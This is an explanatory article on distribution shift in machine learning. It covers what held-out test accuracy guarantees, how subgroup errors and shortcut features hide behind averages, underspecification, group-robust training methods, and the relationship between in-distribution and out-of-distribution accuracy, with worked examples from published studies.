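# Distribution shift and reliability: what test accuracy does and does not guarantee

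## What does a test score promise, and what does a shift change?

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program from examples. To make an image classifier, developers collect photographs, attach the correct answer (the label) to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels. The trained program is called a model. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data (how often each kind of input and label appears) and the distribution of the data the model receives in use. For example, when a hospital buys new scanners, the data its risk model receives shift. Researchers call data from the training distribution in-distribution and data from any other distribution out-of-distribution.

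People quote three figures as "the accuracy" of a model. Training accuracy is the share of its training examples that the model gets right. Test accuracy is the share it gets right among held-out examples, which the developers kept out of training from the start. Accuracy in use, or deployment accuracy, is the share it gets right once people rely on it. Buyers and patients care about accuracy in use, but often nobody measures it because nobody labels those cases with the correct answers, so they rely on the test score instead. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the whole field as depending on the split between training and test data, which he calls "one simple trick".

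### Perfect training accuracy, chance-level test accuracy

The classic demonstration that training accuracy can be worthless comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with one drawn at random. One frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship", so there was no relationship between image and label to learn. The researchers then trained a small version of the image network Inception, with about 1.65 million parameters, without retuning its settings.

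The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When trained with the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 85.75% on the test images, about 76 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues also randomised a gradually increasing fraction of the labels, and test error rose steadily towards 90% while training accuracy stayed perfect. Even on ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Training and test accuracy can also differ widely when the labels are true. A plain three-layer network trained on the true CIFAR10 labels classified 100% of its training images correctly and about 53% of the test images.

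Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, summed up the experiment by saying that training performance might imply "nothing at all" about performance on fresh examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats a separate question, why networks that can memorise noise do so well on real labels, as needing an explanation, but we can use a test set without having one.

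### The guarantee behind a held-out test

Score each test answer as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The model has some true error rate, its average over the entire distribution, which nobody can observe. The test gives a measured error rate over n examples. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 how far apart the two can plausibly be. In the form in which *AutoSpec* (2024), a paper on specifications for neural networks, states his theorem, the probability that they differ by ε or more is at most

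2 × exp(−2nε²).

*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of the number of examples, the margin and the confidence determine the third. For 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.36 percentage points, so a test accuracy of 98.5% puts the true accuracy between about 97.1% and 99.9%. An interval calculated this way misses the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty.

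The formula does not include the size of the model, the number of classes or the difficulty of the task. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that about 2,500 examples are enough to bring the standard deviation of a measured error rate down to one percentage point, whatever the true rate.

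The proof is short, and it shows where the assumptions enter. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, lays it out in general form. Let Δ be the true error minus the measured error, and pick any positive number λ. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds its own mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. Apply this to exp(λΔ). If the n test examples are independent, the mean of exp(λΔ) splits into a product of n small factors, and that product is at most exp(λ²/8n). Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

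Δ ≤ λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

Minimizing the right-hand side over λ gives √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which bounds the gap in one direction. Replacing δ with δ/2 bounds it in both directions and gives the 1.36 points above.

The test data should be independent of the training data when the two are split, but this fails more often than one might think. Ten thousand frames from twenty car journeys are far from ten thousand independent draws, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. K-fold cross-validation, a common method for small data sets, has a related problem. The analyst divides the data into K parts and trains K times, each time testing on the part left out. The K training sets overlap, so the K results depend on each other, and Gorriz warns against using them in formulas that treat them as separate experiments.

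The model must also be fixed before the test. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states that Hoeffding's inequality covers a model fitted on one data set and scored on another, independent one. Training accuracy violates this condition because the training procedure chose the model for its fit to the same examples. A wider margin can account for that choice. With M candidate models, the one-sided margin grows to √(ln(M/δ)/2n), which keeps the claim true for all M at once. The small Inception network has 1.65 million parameters of 32 bits each, so M is 2 to the power of roughly 53 million, and with CIFAR10's 50,000 training images the margin is about 19. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is true but gives no useful information. Sharper theory exists, but Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* still says that such advance guarantees for deep networks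 would require "perhaps trillions or more" examples.

A milder version of the same fault occurs when developers check the test score, change the model, and check again. After enough rounds, they have fitted the model to the test set without training on it. As a remedy, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) proposes that developers query the held-out data only through a differentially private algorithm, which limits how much any single example can affect the output.

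Even a team that meets all these conditions cannot ensure in the laboratory that the data in use will come from the same distribution as the test set. Hoeffding's bound relates the test score to the average over the distribution that produced the test set. If the data in use come from another distribution, the bound still holds for the original average, but users need the average over the new distribution.

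### The average hides its parts

To see what can go wrong, split the inputs into groups, where a group is all inputs that share one combination of attribute values, such as "night and wet road". Write p(z) for the share of group z and R(z) for the model's error rate within it. The overall error rate, which the literature calls the risk, is then

R = Σ p(z) R(z),

a sum over all groups. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises this average on the training data. A rare group adds little to the sum. An absent group has weight zero, and its error rate can be anything from 0 to 100% without moving R at all.

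In an invented example, a camera system in a car names the nearest object ahead. The developers collect photographs to build it, but their drivers mostly stay at home on rainy nights, so the photographs cover the four combinations of light and road surface very unevenly. The test set is a random sample of these photographs.

| Group | Share in training and test data | Share in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
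| Day, dry | 70% | 30% | 99% |
| Day, wet | 20% | 25% | 98% |
| Night, dry | 9.9% | 25% | 97% |
| Night, wet | 0.1% | 20% | 40% |

The expected test score is 0.70 × 99 + 0.20 × 98 + 0.099 × 97 + 0.001 × 40, or 98.5%. Suppose a customer in a rainy northern city buys the system and drives it through the winter. The share of each group changes, and the expected score falls to 86.5%. The model makes about nine times as many errors as before, though its accuracy within each group has not changed.

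The model saw both features in training, where one image in ten showed night and one in five showed a wet road. Breaking the test score down by feature would give 96.4% for all night images and 97.7% for all wet ones, and both figures look healthy. The model fails on wet roads at night, and this shows only in a table that crosses the two features.

Even that table would be imprecise for rare groups. A test set of 10,000 images holds about ten night-wet ones. Say the model gets 4 of the 10 right. The exact 95% interval for its accuracy on the group then runs from roughly 12% to 74%, so the model could be getting most night-wet images wrong or most of them right. A test set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no night-wet images. The overall score doesn't help either, because raising night-wet accuracy from 0 to 100% would raise the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, far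 inside the 1.36-point margin.

By Hoeffding's formula, the team would need about 740 night-wet images to estimate night-wet accuracy to within 5 points at 95% confidence. If such images make up 0.1% of a random collection, the team would have to take some 740,000 photographs to get that many. Sending a driver out on wet nights would be much less work, but somebody would first have to suspect a problem with that group.

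Shares this small are common in research data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the smallest group for ten of its twelve data sets, which cover images, text and medical records. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with different backgrounds, the smallest group has 56 of 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. In a set of chest X-rays from several sites, it has 574 of 338,134, or 0.2%. Because of such groups, researchers often report the average alongside worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the car example, worst-group accuracy is 40%. Overall accuracy cannot fall below that when the shares change, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same.

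### Which part of the distribution moves

In the car example, only the shares changed. Other shifts change the relation between the input and the correct label. The standard names for shifts depend on which part of the distribution changes and which part stays fixed. The joint distribution of the input x and the correct label y can be written as either P(x) times P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the chance of each label given the input, or P(y) times P(x|y), where P(x|y) is the chance of each input given the label.

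Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Covariate shift would not harm a model that gave the right answer for every possible input. Real models are less accurate on some inputs than on others, and covariate shift does harm when it makes the less accurate cases more common.

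Under label shift, the frequency of the answers, P(y), changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, two hospitals may have different disease rates even though the disease looks the same in both. Under concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. Butler and colleagues cite revised treatment protocols, which can change the outcome for patients with the same measurements. They also describe changes of definition, such as medicine's move from the Sepsis-2 criteria, which were based on inflammation, to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which are based on organ dysfunction. That move changed which patients counted as having sepsis, so a model that had learnt the old labels perfectly would now misclassify some of them.

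The categories overlap. When the input fully determines the label, P(y|x) is fixed, and a shift can be both covariate shift and label shift, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes. Several parts of the distribution can also change together, and Butler and colleagues think such joint shifts are more common in healthcare than the pure kinds.

Misdiagnosing a shift leads to the wrong fix. Butler and colleagues open with a fictional sepsis model that does well at the hospital where it was developed and badly at another. The investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently, so they try importance weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new hospital's patients. This is a sensible response to covariate shift, but it barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The same patient would produce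 different readings at each, so the learnt link between vital signs and sepsis no longer holds. Calibrating the devices can fix this problem, which reweighting the training data leaves in place.

Two more terms describe shifts in the groups. In a subpopulation shift, the groups from training change in proportion and no new groups appear. The car example is a subpopulation shift, and also a covariate shift if each photograph has only one correct answer. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines a compositional shift by two conditions. The new data contain at least one combination of attribute values that was absent from training, although each individual value was present, and the distribution of inputs within each combination stays the same between training and use. In the paper's running example, a version of Waterbirds, training shows waterbirds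 on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, and the test adds waterbirds on land.

Yang and colleagues extend "subpopulation shift" to cover attributes missing from training, and in NICO++, one of their twelve data sets, some pairings of class and attribute have no training images. The narrower sense, which excludes such cases, is more useful because the two situations call for different remedies. A developer can give extra weight to a group with 56 images, but not to a group with none.

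Such gaps are hard to avoid because each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible combinations. Ten attributes make 1,024 combinations and twenty make more than a million, so a large dataset can contain every attribute value thousands of times and still have no examples of most combinations.

Suppose the drivers in the car example had never gone out on a rainy night, and the missing 0.1% had come from dry nights instead. With the other accuracies unchanged, the expected test score would be 98.6%, slightly higher than with rainy nights included. The model would get that score whether it named every object correctly on rainy nights or none of them.

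## Why can a model score well for the wrong reason?

A model's behaviour in conditions missing from its test set depends on the features it uses. A feature is any property of the input that a model can detect, such as the shape of an animal or the colour of the ground behind it. Several features often predict the label in the training data, and a training procedure that only minimises average error does not inherently favour the one the developers intended the model to use. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in all the conditions where the model is used.

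In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs by laying a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs but only 20% of the cats. For comparison, they made a balanced version with the watermark on half the photographs of each animal. They scored their networks by the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing gives 50.

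On held-out images with the lopsided watermark, networks trained on such images scored 92.3 and networks trained on balanced images scored 88.7. On balanced test images, the first group scored 79.0 and the second scored 88.6. A developer choosing by the ordinary test score would have picked the networks that relied on the watermark.

Developers often try to catch shortcuts with attribution maps, which colour the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. Clark and colleagues tried five popular methods, and all five highlighted the watermark whether or not the network had learnt to use it, even when the network had never seen a watermark in training. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been correlated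 with the animal during training explained at most 3%.

### The easy feature first, the exceptions by heart

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the standard test bed for shortcuts, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds against a forest. A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of such images and wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

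The researchers started with ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs. After one pass through the training images, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average but 6.7% on its worst group, close to what the background rule would give. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy rose to 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

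So the network learnt to use the background early and learnt the exceptions later, largely by memorising them. Memorisation is the natural explanation for a 40-point gap between training and test accuracy in one group when the average gap is under 3 points. But the network must also have learnt something about birds, because relying on the background alone would have given zero accuracy on that group.

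The same thing happened with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Simplicity bias is one common explanation for why a network learns the background first. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, changes the parameters in many small steps, each of which lowers the error a little. It tends to find features with a simple relation to the label before features with a complicated one, and blue water is simpler to detect than the outline of a pelican. Once the simple feature has removed most of the error, the few remaining mistakes do little to make the network learn the harder feature.

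### A small linear case

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, worked out why a model that is able to memorise may prefer the shortcut. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Take 1,000 training examples whose label y is either +1 or −1, and give each example three kinds of input:

- a core feature, which equals y in 80% of examples and −y in the rest;
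- a shortcut, which equals y in 980 examples (the majority) and −y in 20 (the minority);
- a private coordinate, which is 1 for that example and 0 for every other.

The private coordinate stands for the incidental details that let a large network recognise one particular photograph. The core feature is right 80% of the time in both the majority and the minority.

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Its margin is the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest training example. Finding the classifier with the largest margin amounts to solving

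minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This classifier matters because gradient descent on the usual loss approaches it when a linear model can fit all its training data.

Suppose the classifier puts a weight of 1 on the shortcut and none on the core feature. All 980 majority examples then meet the condition. Each of the 20 minority examples gets a score of −1, where a positive score is correct, so it needs a private weight of size 2, which adds 4 to the sum. The total is 1 + 20 × 4 = 81. If the classifier instead puts a weight of 1 on the core feature and none on the shortcut, 200 examples need private weights, and the total is 1 + 200 × 4 = 801. Even the best weight for the core feature alone, about 0.6, gives a total of about 640. Relying on the shortcut gives a much smaller total because it leaves far fewer examples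 to memorise.

When the classifier may use both features, the smallest total comes from a weight of about 0.92 on the shortcut and 0.07 on the core feature. The resulting classifier fits all 1,000 training examples. On new examples the private weights do nothing, so its predictions always follow the shortcut. It gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so it scores 98% on a test set with the same 2% minority. A classifier that used only the core feature would score 80%.

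Sagawa and colleagues proved a general version in which all the features are noisy. The squared length of a shortcut solution grows with the number of minority examples, while that of any solution using only the core features grows with the total number of examples. With high probability, the model's error on the worst group is at least two thirds if at least 2,000 in 2,001 training examples belong to the majority, the shortcut is nearly noise-free, and the model has enough room to memorise. A model that has no features to memorise with can keep that error below a quarter if it is trained with extra weight on the minority.

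### When the right feature is perfect

The core feature in this example is wrong one time in five, so the shortcut adds information. A bird's shape, however, determines what kind of bird it is. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why models still learn the shortcut when the core feature is always right and just as simple.

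The researchers began with only four kinds of point. The core feature is ±1 and always matches the label, while the shortcut is ±B and usually matches it. The classifier with the largest margin gives the shortcut no weight, because any weight would bring the minority points closer to the boundary. This toy case seems to contain the essentials of Waterbirds but does not reproduce the problem. The researchers identified two things it lacks or obscures, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

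Geometric skew comes from the fact that a larger set of real images takes longer weight vectors to separate. Write ‖w_all‖ for the length needed to separate all the training images by the core features, and ‖w_min‖ for the length needed for the minority alone. When the minority is small, ‖w_min‖ is much smaller, so it is cheaper to let the shortcut handle the majority and use the core features for the rest. With B = 1 and under the paper's conditions, the largest-margin classifier gives the shortcut a weight of at least

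1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖).

If the ratio of lengths is 1 to 25, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut on an image then lowers its score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image that had only the required margin of 1.

Statistical skew affects gradient descent even on the four points, because training stops after a finite number of steps. At the start, every example has about the same loss, so the first step follows the average of y times x over the data. For the shortcut, that average is (2p − 1)B, where p is the share of examples in which the shortcut matches the label. With p = 0.95 it is 0.9B, nearly as large as if the shortcut always matched. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative weight, but only in proportion to 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the weight therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

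Nagarajan and colleagues tested this effect on neural networks. They made a data set in which every image occurred once with the shortcut matching its label and once with the shortcut opposing it, then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the resulting data set still relied more on the shortcut.

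These proofs cover linear models, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect deep networks on harder tasks to fail in further ways.

### Many models with the same score

In the linear case, the shortcut raised the test score, so anyone who repeated the training would get the same defect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied a different situation, in which a training procedure can return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. They call such a procedure underspecified. The models may behave differently after a shift, and arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting parameters, determine which one the developer gets.

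Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model of an epidemic, early case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose early data show a rate of 0.2 per day. A β of 0.4 with a D of 5 and a β of 0.25 with a D of 20 both give exactly that rate, so the early data can't distinguish between them. But the model predicts that the five-day disease will peak with about 15% of the population infected at once, and the twenty-day disease with about 48%.

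For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. In ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, any two copies gave different answers to 51% of the images on average, against 16% for the ordinary test set. The small differences in test accuracy between the copies did not reliably indicate which of them would do better on corrupted images. (Models whose test scores lie far apart raise a separate question.)

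The problem also appeared in a medical model, meant for real use, that detects diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes) from photographs of the retina. Its developers trained it on images from the United States and from eye hospitals in India. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in how the last stage of training was initialised, then tested each on 3,712 ordinary test images and 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

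The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. The new camera's test set was smaller, which adds random variation, but a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size still found excess variation (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost the same calibration (how well predicted risks match actual disease rates) on each of the four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth. A clinic with that camera would want to know which copy it had bought, but could not find out from the developer's test report.

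Similar ambiguity affects much simpler models. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from closely correlated genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British test subjects but varied far more on subjects from other backgrounds, and their performance on the two groups was only weakly related (rank correlation 0.135).

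Because of underspecification, some of the equally accurate models may already behave well after a shift. Developers can look for them with stress tests, such as images from another camera, without giving up ordinary accuracy. This only works for shifts that they think to test.

### Remedies that use group labels

If developers know the shortcut and can mark which training images contradict it, they can change what training minimises. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by 1/p(z), where p(z) is the share of its group z in the training data, so that each group counts equally in the total. (The loss is the graded penalty for wrong or hesitant answers that training minimises in place of the plain error rate.)

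Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, directly targets the group with the highest loss. It looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over z of L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the average loss in group z. This is equivalent to preparing for the worst possible mixture of the known groups, since a weighted average of losses can never exceed the largest one. The training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues (2019) keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and then updates the model in proportion to the group's weight.

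Neither method is reliable if the network can memorise every training example. In the linear example, multiplying the minority's loss by 49 would change nothing, because the largest-margin classifier already fits every example and doesn't depend on group weights. Discarding majority data does help in this example. If 20 majority examples with the usual mix of core features remain beside the 20 minority ones, the shortcut is right only half the time, so its best weight is zero and accuracy becomes 80% in both groups.

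Sagawa and colleagues (2020) saw the same contrast on CelebA. With reweighting, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit all the training images had errors above 60%. A wide network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

The 2019 experiments kept the full data and prevented memorisation instead, either by stopping early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights. With ordinary settings, group DRO reached the same 41.1% on CelebA's worst group as ordinary training. With the strong penalty it reached 86.7%, while ordinary training under that penalty fell to 37.8%. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, they obtained these test accuracies:

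| Data set | Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

MultiNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction in this dataset, so a model can rely on them as a shortcut. Reweighting made results worse there, apparently because it pushed the network to fit the rare groups and do worse on others. Group DRO, which adjusts the group weights during training, avoided this problem. On Waterbirds, it lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points but raised accuracy on the worst group by 27.7 points.

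The researchers tuned their settings on Waterbirds images split evenly between backgrounds. This favours any remedy, because a team with only its own skewed data would not have such images.

A remedy that takes less computation is to retrain only the network's last layer. The earlier layers compute features, and the last layer weighs them to give an answer. Developers leave the earlier layers unchanged after ordinary training and refit the last layer on data balanced by group or, if they lack group labels, by class. This can work because a network that relies on the background may still compute the bird's shape but give it too little weight.

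### How often ordinary training does as well

A specialised method may do well on the data sets it was introduced with but show no advantage in a broader comparison. DomainBed, a benchmark that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published in 2020, covers domain generalisation, in which a model learns from several sources of data and is tested on a new one. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, it found that ordinary training may be as competitive as the best specialised algorithms. Since ordinary training still fails, they take this as a sign that nobody has yet found a substantial improvement.

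Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on their twelve data sets of subpopulation shift. Their main comparison withheld the group labels, which they regard as the most realistic setting. Ordinary training averaged 59.9% accuracy on the worst group, group DRO averaged 64.5%, and last-layer retraining averaged 66.2%, the highest.

But ordinary training beat group DRO on five of the twelve data sets and last-layer retraining on six, sometimes by less than the variation between runs. The entire average gain from last-layer retraining came from Waterbirds, CelebA and two collections of chest X-rays. On one of these, CheXpert, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.8%. Averaged over the other eight data sets, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

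The comparison puts group DRO at a disadvantage because it had no group labels and had to treat each class as a group. Yang and colleagues found that group DRO improved greatly when given group labels. They also found that the specialised methods helped against shortcuts and rare classes, did little for rare attributes, and gave no benefit when an attribute was missing from training.

How developers choose among their trained models can matter as much as the algorithm. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the point with the best overall validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on six of the data sets averaged 15.0 points lower than at the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the point with the best worst-class accuracy reduced that gap to 1.8 points and required no group labels. But models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class,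 so a larger share of their positive answers were false alarms. In medical screening, those false alarms could cancel much of the benefit.

### When the shortcut does no harm

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the conditions in which the model is used. If the watermark still appeared on dog images four times as often as on cat images, the networks of Clark and colleagues that relied on it would keep their 3.6-point lead, and removing the watermark would make them less accurate.

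A distribution shift does not always change which classifier is more accurate. In the linear example, the shortcut classifier's accuracy equals the share of inputs in which the shortcut matches the label. A classifier that uses only the core feature, which can be thought of as the cause of the label, is 80% accurate on every distribution. If a shift cuts the shortcut's share of matches from 98% to 90%, the shortcut classifier's lead shrinks from 18 points to 10. The core-feature classifier is more accurate only when that share falls below 80%.

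Restricting a model to features that carry information about the label can also reduce accuracy because, as Clark and colleagues point out, the model may need an uninformative feature to correct for distortion in an informative one. For example, a watermark that is equally common on cats and dogs carries no information about the animal, but a model that recognises the watermark can allow for the distortion where it covers an ear.

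A developer who keeps a shortcut on these grounds needs a reason to expect the correlation to last, and should check who bears the errors. If the correlation holds in 90% of cases, the shortcut classifier is still wrong about every case in the other 10%. Sometimes deploying the model ends the correlation. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink was useful evidence in the archive because it recorded a doctor's judgement, but a model meant to help make that judgement will be given images of skin that no one has marked yet.

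## Does a higher test score mean higher accuracy after a shift?

A developer who has trained several models usually ships the one with the highest test score. On many public data sets, models with higher test scores also do better after a shift, and the pattern is surprisingly consistent. Choosing by test score would have been a mistake with the watermark models, but the researchers had planted the shortcut in that experiment.

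### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to vision transformers. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution along the horizontal axis and accuracy on data from a different distribution along the vertical axis.

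Both axes use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back to the matching z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Raw accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in percentages can only hold over a limited range. The probit scale is unbounded and stretches the region near 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers the same distance as a rise from 50% to about 61%.

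On these axes the points often lay close to a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b,

a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Data after the shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set built in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
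| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images from ImageNet with the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set built in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
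| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Miller and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. These changes moved models along the line and rarely off it. Theory had not predicted this, because worst-case bounds based on the distance between two distributions allow almost any pattern.

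Every model can lose accuracy after a shift and still lie on the line, with the models in the same order. On an invented line with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 80% test accuracy falls to 63% after the shift, one with 90% falls to 78%, and one with 99% falls to 97%. One likely reason for such a drop is that the new data are harder. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gave each image a confusion score based on the probabilities a model assigned to the classes. The shifted data sets had more high-scoring images, on which error rates were also higher, and this accounted for much of the drop.

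*Data Curation Matters* (2025) points out that a developer needs a and b as well as the test score to predict the accuracy itself. Estimating them takes several models and labelled data from the new conditions, and a developer who has that data can test the model directly.

Later researchers often treat the line as a baseline to subtract. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of image classifiers under gradually changing disturbances, larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones. After the researchers removed the effect of test accuracy, the correlation between size and accuracy after the shift was −0.358 in one family of models, so size added no robustness beyond what test accuracy explained. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses the same kind of correction before comparing results on different shifted test sets, because their shared dependence on test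 accuracy would otherwise hide any other relationship between them.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The pattern did not hold for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise, or for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals for detecting tumours. Among models with 95% test accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this spread.

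### Vertical, flat and falling patterns

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe five patterns in the relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Florian Wenzel and colleagues had observed only the first four in an earlier study.

| Pattern | What happens | Explanation offered |
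|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Better test accuracy goes with better accuracy after the shift | Mild shift |
| Vertical line | Test accuracies are similar, accuracies after the shift differ | Underspecification |
| No clear trend | Both accuracies vary without a pattern | Underspecification on a harder task |
| Flat line near the bottom | No model works after the shift | Severe shift |
| Falling line | Better test accuracy goes with worse accuracy after the shift | Training rewards features that mislead after the shift |

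Teney and colleagues looked for cases where higher test accuracy goes with lower accuracy at the new hospital. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the versions with higher test accuracy tended to be slightly less accurate at the new hospital. The researchers then trained 24,000 more last layers with an added penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Across these models, which covered a much wider range of accuracies, accuracy at the new hospital rose with test accuracy up to a point and then fell.

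Teney and colleagues also proved that a falling line can arise in a linear model. Here is a small case with invented numbers. A model has to predict a quantity y from two features. The first is a reliable feature x, where y equals x plus an error of variance 1. The second is a shortcut s, which equals y plus noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2 after the shift. The model predicts (1 − w)x + ws, so its mean squared error is

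(1 − w)² + w² × (noise variance of the shortcut).

| Weight w on the shortcut | Error on the training distribution | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Ordinary training settles on a shortcut weight of 0.8, where test error is lowest. Raising the weight to 0.2 reduces error both on the training distribution and after the shift, but from 0.2 to 0.8 each further gain on the training distribution makes the model worse after the shift. A researcher who tested only weights below 0.2 would find that models with lower test error also have lower error after the shift, while one who tested weights between 0.2 and 0.8 would find the opposite. Models with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 have the same test error, 0.21, but errors of 2.05 and 3.25 after the shift, so models clustered around the optimum would look like a vertical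 line on a plot of error after the shift against test error.

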